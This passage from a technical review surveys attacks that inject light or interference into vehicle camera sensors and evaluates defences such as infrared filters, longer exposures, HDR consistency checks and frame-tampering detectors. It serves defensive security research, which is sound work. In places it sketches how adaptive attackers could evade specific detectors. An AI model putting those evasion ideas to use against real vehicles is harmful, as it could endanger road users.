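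Choosing a new starting row takes just over 10 random bits per frame. Reordering all 1,080 rows takes about 9,300, or some 280,000 bits per second at 30 frames per second. A chip would probably generate these from a short secret key with a cipher. The key has to differ from camera to camera, and the sequence must not restart from the same point each time the car is switched on. The sensor itself could supply the key. *CMOS Image Sensor based Physical Unclonable Function for Coherent Sensor-level Authentication* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) uses small manufacturing differences between pixels to give each chip its own digital signature. The signature was designed to authenticate cameras, and using it to generate row orders would be a new application. A designer would also have to check whether the row addresses leak through the camera's power wire, as the start of each frame does.

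Much of this technology is older than the attacks. In March 2015, Kannermark and Johannesson (2015) received a US patent, *Device and a method for image acquisition*, on starting the exposure of a sensor's rows in a "substantially random order". The European version, *A device and a method for image acquisition* (2015), dates back to an application from October 2012. Another patent document, *Pixel Arrays, Image Sensors, Image Sensing Systems and Digital Imaging Systems*, describes reducing line noise with a chip that reads pixels from several rows at once in a random pattern and a unit that puts them back in place.

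No maker appears to sell a sensor with random row readout for any use. Gu and colleagues got the results in their 2010 paper from simulations based on real photographs and high-speed video, and expected to have a fully programmable chip within 18 months of the paper. They obtained a patent, *Methods and systems for coded rolling shutter*, in 2015. Guo and colleagues cited the 2010 paper when they recommended shuffled rows in 2024.

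Real chips can at least read rows out of the usual order. Wocial, Stefanov and colleagues, in *A Method to Achieve High Dynamic Range in a CMOS Image Sensor*, read selected rows several times within an interlaced sequence and added up the results, which let bright areas hold about 50 times as much signal. Honda, Kawamura and colleagues (2013), in *Imaging systems with column randomizing circuits*, patented circuits that randomise columns. Randomising columns would not help here, because all the pixels in a row would still collect light at the same time and the stripe would stay where it was.

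## Filters, longer exposure and high dynamic range

Most vehicle cameras already have features that change how injected light appears in the picture. An infrared filter can block light that people cannot see, a longer exposure averages out flicker, and HDR can keep a very bright spot from hiding what is around it. Engineers developed them to cope with glare, darkness and flashing lamps, but a carmaker could also use them against an attacker without waiting for a new readout design.

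Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) argue for this approach in *SoK*, a review of security along the camera's processing pipeline (not the 2025 review of sensor attacks with the same short title). They compared 42 papers on camera security with 35 on image quality and robustness, and found that researchers in the two fields were largely unaware of each other's work. They matched types of attack with imaging improvements that might weaken them, but tested only one pair, HDR against a blinding laser. They also warned that better image processing could give attackers something new to exploit, as HDR has since done.

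### Infrared filters

People can see light with wavelengths up to about 760 nanometres, while silicon sensors respond up to about 1,000. A filter that blocks the wavelengths in between stops the light from an infrared patch on a traffic sign before it reaches the sensor.

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, the researchers photographed their spinning infrared display in front of a sign using the same sensor with and without a filter. Two classifiers got every unfiltered image wrong, but they got every filtered image right, with an average confidence of about 93%. A second display pattern gave the same result. The filter should work equally well with any recognition software, because it keeps the false light out of the image. Sato and colleagues tested their infrared laser on four infrared-sensitive cameras, so their high success rates do not apply to cameras with such a filter.

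The main drawback of infrared-blocking filters is poorer night vision. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* calls filters infeasible for cars because infrared light helps cameras work in the dark and detect lane markings. It lists Mobileye and Mercedes among the companies whose systems stay sensitive to infrared. It also objects to the price, since Tesla sold more than 600,000 electric cars in the United States in 2023, each with several cameras. The price argument is weak because ordinary consumer cameras include such filters. The night-vision argument is stronger, but neither paper measured how many pedestrians or lane markings a filtered camera would miss.

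A carmaker could limit the loss of night vision by filtering only the camera that reads signs and traffic lights, if the car has a second camera covering the same view. Some experimental sensors could give accurate colour by day and stay sensitive to infrared at night, but they would still leave the car exposed after dark, when the spinning display works best. Treating the signs instead is less promising. *Targeted Physical Evasion* reports that infrared-absorbing film made a sign considerably harder to recognise in ordinary light.

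No filter blocks all infrared light, so an attacker could try more power. If a filter lets through 1% of the light, the attacker needs 100 times as much to produce the same patch. Switching to visible light is easier. *Spectrum Strikes Back* reports a test with coloured LEDs in place of the infrared ones. Blue, cyan and magenta circles caused misclassification in every image of a stop sign at 5 to 20 metres, while red, green and yellow circles did so less often. People can see these lights, so the filter at least prevents the attacker from hiding the attack. It does not stop colour stripes made with visible light.

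### Colour filters other than Bayer

The colour filters on the pixels also affect how a camera records injected light. Some automotive sensors use variants of the Bayer mosaic with clear pixels. These respond to all colours and collect more light, which helps at night. In each block of four pixels, an RCCC sensor has one red and three clear, while an RCCB sensor has one red, two clear and one blue.

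Kühr and colleagues found no attack or defence that considered this choice, and listed it as a research gap. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* cites a later attack, by Xia and Chen in 2024, that exploits the filter mosaic to inject a hidden traffic sign. Engineers have compared how well different mosaics show traffic signals, but they treated this as a question of image quality.

We can only infer how a clear-pixel sensor would respond to a colour stripe. On an RCCC sensor, a red lamp gives similar readings in the red and clear pixels, while a green lamp registers almost entirely in the clear ones. Suppose a red lamp reads 100 in both, and an attacker adds green light that reads 100 in the clear pixels. The red pixel stays near 100 and the clear pixels rise to 200, so the lamp looks less red. A Bayer sensor would also show that the added light was green, but an RCCC sensor has no separate green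 or blue reading, so it could not tell green light from blue. Software that checks for implausible colours would therefore have less colour information to use.

Clear pixels need less time to collect the same amount of light. Shorter exposures at night would make a stripe narrower and leave more of the picture intact, but a narrow stripe is also better for spoofing a traffic light. Comparing sensors that differ only in their colour filters would show which effect matters more.

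### Longer exposures

Longer exposures stopped the targeted version of GhostStripe, the flickering-LED attack on traffic signs, because they blur its stripes. On the camera that Guo and colleagues used, two rows 50 apart start collecting light 1.5 milliseconds apart. With a 1-millisecond exposure, their exposures don't overlap, so the rows can record completely different colours. With a 4-millisecond exposure (1/250 of a second), they overlap for 62.5% of the exposure, and the colours blend.

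Even at 1/250 of a second, the classifier often misread the sign at short distances, although the attackers could no longer choose which wrong answer it gave. Small random changes in exposure would not help much either. Guo and colleagues prepared attacks for four exposures between 1/750 and 1/2000 of a second, and each attack worked over a wide range of actual exposures. The attacks failed only when the actual exposure was longer than about 1/500 of a second.

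Guo and colleagues object to long exposures because they cause motion blur, citing a general photography guide. The blur is easy to estimate for their camera. The estimates in the table are for a car travelling at 50 km/h towards a sign 15 metres ahead and 3 metres to the side and, separately, for a car turning at 30 degrees per second. The sign is 75 centimetres wide and about 200 pixels across in the image.

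| Exposure, in seconds | Rows touched by a very short flash | Blur of the sign, in pixels | Blur during the turn, in pixels | GhostStripe's targeted version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 33 | 0.7 | 2 | Worked at all tested distances |
| 1/750 | 44 | 1 | 3 | Worked at all tested distances |
| 1/500 | 67 | 1.5 | 4 | Worked nearer than 17.5 metres |
| 1/250 | 133 | 3 | 8 | Never produced the chosen sign |
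| 1/100 | 333 | 7 | 21 | Not tested |

At 1/250 of a second, the sign is blurred by about 1.5% of its width, which should hardly affect recognition. Blur affects small, distant objects more. A traffic-light lamp 30 centimetres wide and 50 metres away covers only about 24 pixels, so the blur during a turn is a third of its width. Motion blur is therefore a good reason to avoid 1/100 of a second, but a weaker reason to rule out 1/250, at least at town speeds.

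In daytime, too much light is a bigger obstacle to longer exposure. Köhler and colleagues' surveillance camera used an exposure of 32 microseconds in sunshine. Increasing that to 4 milliseconds would overexpose the picture unless the camera reduced the incoming light by a factor of 125. A fixed dark filter could do this, but it would ruin night vision, so the camera would need an adjustable aperture or less sensitive pixels.

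Dimming the light in this way weakens a stripe. If a camera admits a quarter of the light and exposes for four times as long, the scene looks as bright as before, but a very short flash produces a stripe that is a quarter as bright and covers about four times as many rows. An attacker can compensate with a brighter or longer flash, but the stripe stays wide, so longer exposures work better against spoofing than against denial of service.

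Longer exposures also make some other attacks easier. A camera records the whole pattern from the spinning infrared display only if the exposure lasts at least one rotation. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* says that this limits the attack to dawn and night-time, because daylight exposures catch only part of the pattern. Permanently longer exposures would remove that limit, unless the camera also had an infrared filter.

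### Sensors that suppress LED flicker

Carmakers already have a reason to use long exposures. Many LED traffic lights and signs flash too quickly for people to notice, and a short exposure can fall between two flashes. If a signal flashes 100 times a second for 1 millisecond each time, a 0.2-millisecond exposure overlaps a flash only 12% of the time, so the lamp looks dark in most frames. A 10-millisecond exposure covers a full cycle and always includes the light.

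A normal pixel would saturate during such a long exposure in daylight. One solution is to give each pixel a second, less sensitive light detector that can collect light for the whole cycle. Another is to combine several exposures. Kühr and colleagues say that many automotive sensors already include LED flicker mitigation, often as a proprietary method built into the chip. They add that a separate processor can also do it.

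Apparently no one has published a test of such a sensor against colour stripes. By the rows-touched formula, a 10-millisecond exposure spreads even the shortest flash over 333 rows on Guo and colleagues' camera, nearly a third of the picture. The stripe is wide but faint, because each row collects the brief flash along with 10 milliseconds of ordinary light. If the flashes repeat every 10 milliseconds, each row receives the same amount of light from them and the stripes merge into an even tint. A 10-millisecond exposure should disrupt GhostStripe's fine patterns, since an exposure of only 4 milliseconds defeated the targeted version.

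Flicker mitigation makes the sensor more likely to record any flash, including a malicious one, so an attacker with enough power could tint a large part of the frame. Sharp stripes could also survive if the sensor, when combining its measurements into the finished image, takes bright areas such as a lit sign from a shorter exposure. A useful test would be to film the same flickering light with mitigation on and off, and save the separate measurements as well as the final picture.

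### HDR against a steady beam

High dynamic range (HDR) imaging that merges several exposures could help against a laser that blinds the camera, because the shortest exposure may still show objects near the beam.

Kühr and colleagues tested HDR by placing a stop sign 10 metres from a small Raspberry Pi camera and pointing a steady laser at the camera from just below the sign. Before the attack, the detection software found the sign with a score of 0.9996. With the laser on, it missed the sign when HDR was off and found it with a score of 0.9895 when HDR was on. The red channel was saturated around the beam in both pictures taken during the attack, but the HDR picture had stronger green and blue values. The researchers suggest that this better colour separation made the sign detectable again.

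HDR did not remove every error. Under the laser, the software also mistook a building for a train, with a score of 0.9923 without HDR and 0.9672 with it.

The reported comparison covers one scene, one laser colour and one detection model, with a single score for each condition. Such a score can change with small differences in exposure or in how the beam scatters in the lens, so the result shows that HDR can help but not how often. The test also used a steady laser, so it doesn't show how well HDR handles pulsed light, which affects it differently. Kühr and colleagues built the test equipment for about $70 and published their software, so other researchers could cheaply repeat the test with many scenes and lasers.

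### Pulsed light against HDR

Combining several exposures works only if the lighting stays the same while the camera takes them. Domeke and colleagues violated this condition with pulsed light. They cite one sensor design whose three exposures last about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. A pulse is much more likely to fall within the longest exposure than within the shortest, so the exposures give inconsistent readings of the scene's brightness.

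In a common method of merging, the processor divides each pixel value by its exposure time to estimate the brightness of the scene, and then takes a weighted average:

estimated brightness = sum of (weight × pixel value / exposure time) / sum of weights

Injected light can make a picture darker. Suppose the true brightness is 10, the three exposures have equal weight, and a pulse raises the estimate from the long exposure to 100. The average becomes (10 + 10 + 100) / 3 = 40. The next processing step, which compresses the brightness range to fit a normal image, may then overestimate the whole scene's brightness and darken the picture too much. If the pulse saturates the long exposure instead, the processor may ignore that exposure. At night, the shorter exposures contain little signal, so the picture is again too dark.

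The clearest evidence that timing matters comes from a Wyze home security camera. Its median picture brightness was 11 with no added light, 68 under steady light and 82 under randomly timed flashes, but the attack's regular pulses lowered it to 9. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames lost at least 80% of their brightness compared with frames under steady light. Several other cameras mostly produced brighter pictures. On the same comparison, a camera without HDR lost at least half its brightness in 27% of frames, although its picture rarely became almost black. Pulsed light can therefore disturb a camera in ways that don't depend on merging exposures.

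The vehicle test used a comma 3X, a camera and computer unit that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot. The car was parked, with the light source 3 metres directly in front of the camera. In 23 of 100 frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame its contrast with the background fell by 90.8%. But in the median frame, the cone area became brighter. A speed-limit sign and a pedestrian also became brighter, and the main problem in those trials was glare.

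During the attack, OpenPilot's screen stopped showing the planned path, which had appeared green on a clear road and red when an object blocked the way. Domeke and colleagues could not see the software's internal decisions, so they do not claim that detection or steering failed. They compared the attack only with having the light off, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from simple glare. Some attacked frames contained a dark horizontal band, which the rolling shutter may have caused.

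The attack works best in the dark and at close range. In simulation, the effect fell sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime the attack never changed the picture's brightness by more than about 8%. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness was about 60 units in darkness but only 6 at 27 lux, which is still dim. A parked car a few metres from the light is close to the best case for the attacker, and the test does not show what would happen to a car approaching on a lit road.

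### Rejecting the inconsistent exposure

Domeke and colleagues also proposed a defence that checks the exposures before the processor merges them. It works in five steps:

1. The camera takes a short, a medium and a long exposure.
2. The software calculates an overall brightness value for each.
3. It compares each value with a clean or recent reference for the same exposure length.
4. If one value differs by more than a set threshold, the software marks that exposure as corrupted.
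5. It leaves out the marked exposure, or gives it almost no weight, and merges the other two.

The vehicle still gets a picture, whereas a defence that rejected whole frames would leave it with none. The researchers tested the method on 756 simulated night scenes in which they had corrupted the long exposure. It caught every corrupted exposure and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error fell from 60.46% to 12.60%.

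The test ran in the researchers' own HDR software because commercial cameras do not give access to their separate exposures. It only ever corrupted the long exposure. In a moving car, the reference would have to come from recent frames, and entering a tunnel or meeting oncoming headlights could also change the brightness suddenly. The researchers acknowledge that harmless lighting changes could cause false alarms, and their zero false-rejection rate does not cover such cases.

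Speed is also a problem for now. The unoptimised program added a median of 108.85 milliseconds per picture, more than three frame periods at 30 frames per second. Comparing three brightness values is a simple calculation, so dedicated hardware could probably do it much faster.

An adaptive attacker could get round the method in several ways. Corrupting two exposures would defeat a filter that can reject only one. Raising the light slowly might shift a reference based on recent frames without crossing the threshold. The attacker could also corrupt the long exposure in every frame, so that the defence always rejects it. With the exposure times given above, the camera would then have to capture dark areas with the 6.25-millisecond exposure, which collects only an eighth as much light. The picture would be less distorted than without the defence, but a pedestrian in dark clothing could still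 disappear from it.

Domeke and colleagues suggest two further measures that they did not test. One is to vary the timing of the exposures slightly at random, which would make it harder for regular pulses to hit the same exposure each time. This would probably protect short exposures better than long ones, because a 50-millisecond exposure catches some pulses from a rapid series no matter when it starts. The other is to light the scene with the camera's own lamp, so that the injected light makes less difference. Cars already do this to some extent with their headlights.

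### Capturing the whole range at once

Some HDR sensors avoid most of the timing problem by measuring bright and dark areas at the same time. Each pixel in a split-pixel sensor has a large, sensitive light detector and a small, less sensitive one. Domeke and colleagues excluded such designs from their study and do not expect the attack to transfer directly to them. A pulse that reaches both detectors during the same exposure adds light to both measurements, so the measurements still agree.

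These sensors may also be harder to blind. *ISETHDR* (2024) describes a set of simulated driving scenes and models a split-pixel sensor based on an OMNIVISION design. In one night scene, lens flare saturated much of the image from the large detectors. The small detectors preserved contrast there, so a motorcyclist was easier to see in the combined image, while a deer in a dark area stayed visible. The sensor was simulated and the flare was ordinary glare, but the same advantage should apply to a steady laser until it saturates the small detectors too.

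A split-pixel sensor with a rolling shutter can still record colour stripes. If its small detector has a longer exposure to suppress LED flicker, the two detectors will also collect light over different periods, and a pulse could again give them conflicting readings. A buyer who wants protection from pulsed light therefore needs to know both detectors' exposure times as well as the type of HDR.

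## Detecting tampered frames

Most of the defences so far need new hardware. Cars already on the road would need a replacement camera, which Köhler and colleagues expect to cost far more than choosing a different sensor at the design stage. A detector is a program that marks each finished frame as clean or tampered, so a carmaker could send it to existing vehicles as a software update. It doesn't remove the false light from the picture, and the vehicle still needs a safe way to respond when a frame is marked as tampered.

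Few researchers have concentrated on detecting tampered frames. Of the 42 security papers that Kühr and colleagues reviewed in *SoK*, four were purely about defence. One of those was about detecting blinded cameras, and none dealt with the sensor itself. Surveillance cameras already have basic tamper checks, which raise an alarm if the picture becomes too bright or too dark, or if the whole picture suddenly changes. Such checks can work against crude attacks. When Domeke and colleagues used pulsed light to darken the picture from a Wyze home camera, the camera's built-in low-visibility response came on in all ten trials, but it never did under steady light or randomly timed flashes.

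### Why comparing frames misses stripes

The simplest way to look for stripes is to compare each frame with the one before and raise an alarm if they differ too much. Köhler and colleagues tried this on ten pairs of consecutive frames from each of 100 driving videos. They left the earlier frame of each pair clean, added either stripes or a blinding pattern to the later one, and scored the difference with three standard measures.

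The best known of these is the structural similarity index (SSIM). It compares small windows of the two images for average brightness, contrast and the arrangement of light and dark, then averages the results over the whole picture. A multi-scale version repeats the comparison on smaller copies of the images. The universal quality index is an older, simpler version of SSIM. Identical images score 1 on all three measures, so the researchers reversed the scale so that a higher score meant a larger change.

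The software raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. A low threshold catches more attacks but flags more clean frames. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting the share of attacks caught against the false alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked pair scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

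| Measure | Area for blinding | Area for stripes, 32-microsecond exposure | Area for stripes, 200-microsecond exposure and shorter pulses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Universal quality index | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

A vehicle needs a threshold that clean frames almost never cross, and an area of 0.80 does not guarantee good detection at such a threshold. With the multi-scale measure, the 32-microsecond exposure and a threshold that no clean pair crossed, the software detected every blinded frame but only 6.55% of the striped ones.

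The stripes in that test covered about two fifths of the picture, by the rows-touched formula, but they were faint because each row collected light for such a short time. A moving car also changes most of the picture from one frame to the next, so the threshold has to be higher than the change caused by a passing lorry or a bend in the road. Longer pulses made the stripes easier to detect.

The test was too easy for the detector because it always compared a clean frame with an attacked one. A steady attack produces such a pair only when it begins. If the stripe then stays in place, both frames contain it, and the difference between them falls back to the level seen in ordinary traffic. An adaptive attacker could hide even the start of the attack by raising the light gradually over several frames.

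### A small classifier inside the object detector

Köhler and colleagues therefore built a detector that needs only one frame. It reuses part of the neural network that already finds cars and pedestrians, and works in four steps:

1. The object detector's first convolutional layer runs as usual. It slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a simple local pattern, such as an edge or a change of colour.
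2. An added convolutional layer with 32 filters combines these responses into patterns that help to separate striped frames from clean ones.
3. A step called global max pooling keeps only the strongest response of each of the 32 filters, wherever in the picture it occurred. This reduces the frame to 32 numbers, and a stripe counts the same at any height.
4. A final layer combines the 32 numbers into a score between 0 and 1. The software marks the frame as attacked if the score is above 0.5.

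Early layers suit this task because they respond to fine detail, while later ones respond to whole objects. Training changed only the added layers, so the object detector works exactly as before.

They used about 6,500 stripe patterns, recorded with the surveillance camera, and 20,880 frames from 180 driving videos. They split both into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and made attacked frames by overlaying a pattern on a clean frame. The table gives the results for four versions of the object detector, each tested on 3,560 frames.

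| Object detector and its base network | Accuracy | Attacks missed | False alarms | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, MobileNet v2 | 98.8% | 32 | 10 | 0.57% |
| SSD, Inception v2 | 99.5% | 18 | 0 | 0.13% |
| Faster R-CNN, Inception v2 | 99.6% | 7 | 9 | −0.11% |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 99.0% | 25 | 11 | 1.38% |

The detector adds negligible running time because the network has to compute its first layer anyway. One version appears to run faster with the detector than without it, but the timings varied by 4 to 5%, so the difference is noise. The researchers measured the timings on a powerful desktop graphics card. A car's computer may be slower, but it would also take longer to detect objects.

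The error counts are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't say how many of the 3,560 frames were clean. If half were, ten false alarms would be a rate of about 0.6%. Even the version with no false alarms in 1,780 clean frames could then have a true rate of up to 0.17%, by the usual 95% limit for independent trials. For a camera that takes 30 frames per second, that would be about three false alarms a minute. A carmaker could reduce false alarms by raising the threshold above 0.5, but the detector would then miss more attacks.

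A bigger doubt is whether the network learned to recognise the stripes themselves. The stripes and the videos came from different cameras, so the classifier could have relied on the surveillance camera's noise instead. When the researchers extracted the stripes from their recordings, they also discarded pixels with values of 10 or less out of 255. This may have left a small step at the edges of the overlaid stripes, where a real stripe fades out, and the classifier could have learned to recognise that step. Köhler and colleagues had already photographed stripes with seven different cameras, so the detector could easily have been tested on those pictures.

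All the patterns also came from one blue laser. An attacker who wants a red traffic light to look green would use green light, and the test didn't show that a classifier trained on blue stripes would detect green ones. This is probably easy to fix, since a developer can recolour the recorded patterns and retrain the classifier.

Long exposures may be harder to deal with. The brightness of a stripe rises from nothing to its full value over several rows:

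rows in a stripe's edge ≈ the shorter of pulse length and exposure time / row interval

With a 32-microsecond exposure and a row interval of 18.5 microseconds, the edge is at most about two rows wide, so a small filter can detect it easily. The longest pulses in the recordings lasted about half a millisecond, so no edge in the training data could be wider than about 29 rows. At the 4-millisecond exposure in the earlier example, a long pulse can spread the edge over 216 rows. Each early filter covers only a small patch of the image, where the stripe would look like an almost even tint. Since stripes that wide are poorly suited to spoofing, the detector is more likely to miss a denial-of-service attack at dusk than a successful spoof.

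Köhler and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker. Someone with a copy of the car's software could prepare stripes offline and aim for a low detector score as well. Guo and colleagues optimised GhostStripe's flickering LEDs against a known classifier in much the same way. Even without such preparation, GhostStripe might go unnoticed, because its stripes cover only the sign, whereas the detector was trained on stripes made by shining light into the lens.

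Harmless lamps, such as flickering LEDs in tunnels and car parks, can also cause stripes, so a fair test of the false alarm rate would have to include them.

### Pixels that never receive light

Newer detection work has dealt more with interference and infrared light than with stripes. Zhang and colleagues detect electromagnetic injection with the covered pixels that most sensors already use to measure their baseline. These pixels lie in a few columns beside the image, so every row contains some, and their readings travel through the same electronics and cable as the rest of the row. Because no light reaches these pixels, their readings should stay close to the baseline whatever the camera is pointing at.

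In the tests, clean readings averaged about 16 on the sensor's raw scale, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1.5. Under interference, the average rose only to about 24, but the standard deviation rose to about 40 and the highest readings reached several hundred.

Zhang and colleagues describe the detector with a simple model. Let K be the reading of a covered pixel and n its random noise, so that K = n in a clean frame. Let N(x) be the probability that the noise is at most x. The detector raises an alarm if K is greater than a threshold θ. Interference that adds an amount δ changes the reading to n + δ, which stays below the threshold with probability N(θ − δ). If the attacker has to alter r rows, and the noise in each row is independent, then

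probability of evading detection = (N(θ − δ))^r

An attacker with a 90% chance of going undetected on each row has only a 1.5% chance of going undetected on all 40 rows.

The paper's formula for the threshold appears to contain a slip. It sets θ = N⁻¹(ε) for a small tolerance ε, so the noise stays below θ with probability ε. With ε at 0.1%, the noise would exceed θ 99.9% of the time, and nearly every clean reading would cause an alarm. The formula makes sense with 1 − ε in place of ε, which gives a false alarm rate of ε per reading.

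Even then, the way the detector combines rows causes trouble. It flags a frame if any row crosses the threshold. With a false alarm rate of 0.1% per row and 1,080 independent rows, the share of clean frames it would flag is

1 − 0.999^1,080 ≈ 66%

A frame passes only if every row passes, which makes evasion unlikely but also makes a clean frame unlikely to pass. To flag only 0.1% of clean frames, the false-alarm rate per row has to be about one in a million. If the noise follows a bell curve, the threshold must rise from 3.1 to 4.8 standard deviations above the average. An attack that shifts 40 rows by three standard deviations would then escape about 21% of the time, whereas it would almost never escape with the lower threshold. A shift of that size is only four or five units on the raw scale, far smaller than the disturbances in the tests, so the higher threshold is still worth using.

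The researchers chose their thresholds from measured data. Using 16 covered columns and flagging a frame if any value was above 21.69, they got an area under the ROC curve of 0.996 and an equal error rate of 0.025. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks missed equals the share of clean frames wrongly flagged. These results are hard to reconcile with the noise they measured. The 21.69 threshold is 3.9 standard deviations above the clean average, and the 16 columns contain 31,104 pixels. If the noise followed a bell curve, at least one pixel would cross the threshold in about four out of five clean frames. Perhaps the software compared one value per row, such as an average, or the noise had fewer extreme values than a bell curve.

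A second version of the detector avoids the problem by calculating a single standard deviation per frame across all the covered pixels. This version produced the headline results in the paper's abstract, an area of 99.6% and an equal error rate of 0.027. Across four sensors, the area ranged from 98.0% to 99.6% and the equal error rate from 0.009 to 0.042. The best threshold varied from 3.0 to 5.8, so each sensor model needs its own calibration. The calculation takes about 0.14 milliseconds per frame on a Raspberry Pi.

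An equal error rate of 0.027 still means that the detector flags 2.7% of clean frames. Zhang and colleagues argue that errors rarely persist, and calculate that the chance of missing an attack in all 30 frames of one second is 0.027^30, or about 10^−47. They calculate the same chance for 30 false alarms in a row. But the two calculations assume different alarm rules. If one flagged frame triggers an alarm, an attack has to go undetected in all 30 frames to succeed, but 56% of clean seconds cause a false alarm. Requiring all 30 frames to be flagged almost eliminates false alarms, but the detector then misses 56% of attacks. The researchers also mention a majority vote, which would keep both errors tiny if the frames were independent. They probably aren't, since interference too weak to trigger the detector in one frame will usually be too weak in the next.

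The test conditions were also mild. At 20 centimetres from the antenna, the interference affected neither the picture nor the covered pixels, so the results describe attacks from 15 centimetres or less. Zhang and colleagues argue that distance doesn't matter to the detector, because any interference strong enough to disturb the picture will also disturb the covered pixels. That is plausible, and in their tests the covered pixels reacted even when the strips in the picture were barely visible. Heat is a greater concern, because chips in vehicle cameras can get much hotter than the 14 to 50 °C at which they found stable readings, and the noise of an unlit pixel grows quickly with temperature.

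Installing the detector would take more than an ordinary software update, because most commercial sensors don't let users read the covered pixels. The researchers imitated these pixels by masking part of the sensor with opaque material. A sensor maker would have to add the check to its firmware or give carmakers access to the readings. Zhang and colleagues report that a leading sensor manufacturer has confirmed that this is feasible.

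A carmaker without that access could look for the coloured strips in the picture itself. The researchers also trained a neural network to do this, using narrow slices of street scenes, and it made no mistakes. However, they cut 9,000 slices from only 90 pictures before dividing them into training and test sets, so slices of the same picture could end up in both sets, which makes the task much easier. They say such a network would need far more varied data, because ordinary scenes can resemble an attack.

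An attacker who knows about the covered pixels could try to corrupt the image without affecting them, by pausing the interference while the sensor sends them. The sensor sends the pixels of a row one after another, so for 16 covered pixels in a row of 1,920, the pause would take up less than 1% of the row's time. The paper's threat model allows for an attacker who knows the data format and can generate any waveform, but its experiments used a plain sine wave. Pausing at the right moment would require following the camera's row timing from outside to within a small fraction of a microsecond, which nobody in these studies has done.

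Covered pixels should not react to injected light, because the shield that blocks daylight also blocks a laser. Only light strong enough to leak under the shield or spill over from neighbouring pixels might show up. Covered pixels therefore can't be used to detect colour stripes, but they can help identify the cause of false colour. If false colour appears in the picture and the covered pixels show no disturbance, the cause is probably light. If they are disturbed too, the cause is more likely interference in the electronics or the cable.

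Neither check would detect an attacker who replaces image data on the vehicle's network. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) describes countering this attack by continually changing the width of the camera's frames. A stripe with the wrong width is distorted when the receiver assembles the picture, so the software no longer recognises the stop sign that the attacker inserted. At 20 frames per second, with three bits per frame to choose the width, the attacker's longest successful run in 259 seconds lasted three frames (0.15 seconds). The paper gives the probability of such a run as 0.19%, which is about the chance of guessing one of eight widths correctly three times in a row. The method cannot help against injected light, because the light enters before the camera forms the frame, and the frame therefore still has the correct width.

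### Infrared patches on signs

Sato and colleagues proposed a detector for the patches that their infrared laser puts on traffic signs. It relies on the patch's false colour and on speckle, a grainy pattern of bright and dark dots. Speckle forms when laser light hits a rough surface, such as a sign, and the reflected waves interfere with each other.

The detector starts with the box that the recognition software has drawn around the sign. Inside the box, it selects pixels whose colours match those the researchers had measured for infrared light on that camera. On one automotive sensor, these colours were orange tones in daylight and purple in the dark. The detector then blurs the image to separate smooth areas from fine grain, and reports an attack if more than 1% of the selected region varies strongly between neighbouring pixels.

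The researchers tested the detector on randomly chosen pictures from their outdoor experiments, with 75 clean and 75 attacked images each for day and night. In daylight, it caught 96% of the attacks and flagged 2.7% of the clean images. At night it caught 92% and flagged 6.7%. The paper's abstract gives only the 96%, but the night figures matter more because night vision is the main reason for leaving out the infrared filter. The false alarms amounted to two images in daylight and five at night, and with samples this small, the true rates could be as high as about 9% in daylight and 15% at night.

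The test included only stop signs and speed-limit signs. Orange roadworks signs are close to the daytime colours the detector looks for, and dirt, scratches or wet reflections could produce the grain. The colour ranges also depend on the sensor, so a carmaker would have to measure them again for each camera model.

An adaptive attacker could most easily evade the grain test by changing the light source. Speckle comes from the orderly waves of a laser, and LEDs produce hardly any. The spinning display in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* uses infrared LEDs, so its patches should be much smoother and could pass the test. An attacker who stays with a laser could make the patch bright enough to saturate the sensor, which would remove much of the grain but also much of the false colour. Sato and colleagues chose not to test earlier detectors of suspicious patches because adaptive attackers generally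 defeat them. The same objection applies to their own method, which they present as a proof of concept.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* also proposes a detector, based on the colour errors that infrared light causes in a particular sensor. This is a better basis for detecting LEDs, because the false colour does not depend on speckle. The detector would still need calibration for each sensor, and it would find no infrared error if the attacker switched to visible LEDs. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* describes an attack that projects infrared light through a patterned film. Its algorithm searches for a pattern of small patches that makes the classifier give an answer the attacker has chosen. An attacker with a copy of the detector could also make the search reject any pattern that the detector flags.

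### Flare, projected images and damaged lenses

A detector for bright or flashing light has to handle the lights of emergency vehicles. Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, studied how these lights affect driver assistance, citing 16 documented crashes of Teslas into parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines while Autopilot was on. They found that the lights cause flare in the camera image, which can make the software miss objects near the vehicle. An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Feldman and colleagues also tested four programs that remove flare and found them too slow and not good enough for driving.

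A detector that treats coloured, flashing glare as a sign of attack would also go off at every ambulance flashing its lights. The glare does make the picture less reliable, but the detector couldn't determine whether anyone intended that. It would probably be more useful for the detector to estimate how much of the picture is still reliable. Developers could test this with ordinary emergency lights, without having to guess what an attacker might do.

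Attackers can also use flare to add a false image. In *GhostImage* (2020), the attacker shines a projector into the camera so that reflections between the lenses form a faint picture, or ghost, on top of a real object. The ghost has to cover the object almost completely, so the attacker has to track a moving camera accurately. The projector itself also appears in the frame as a bright light because of the lens arrangement.

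In an ordinary, well-centred lens, a light and its ghosts (false images caused by reflections inside the lens) lie roughly on a straight line through the centre of the image. Software could flag a sign that lies on such a line with a bright light, especially if the sign moves when the light does. An attacker cannot change the geometry of the lens, but could place the projector near headlights or street lamps, where many real signs would line up with some light by chance. The check would need testing at night on busy roads to measure how many false alarms it causes.

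*Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* describes an attack that damages the lens so that the camera produces artefacts. The paper's defence is to inspect the optics, since nothing is wrong with the scene. A detector could help decide when an inspection is due, because a scratch stays in the same place on the lens and its effects return wherever the car goes, whereas artefacts from a roadside lamp or laser disappear once the car has passed.

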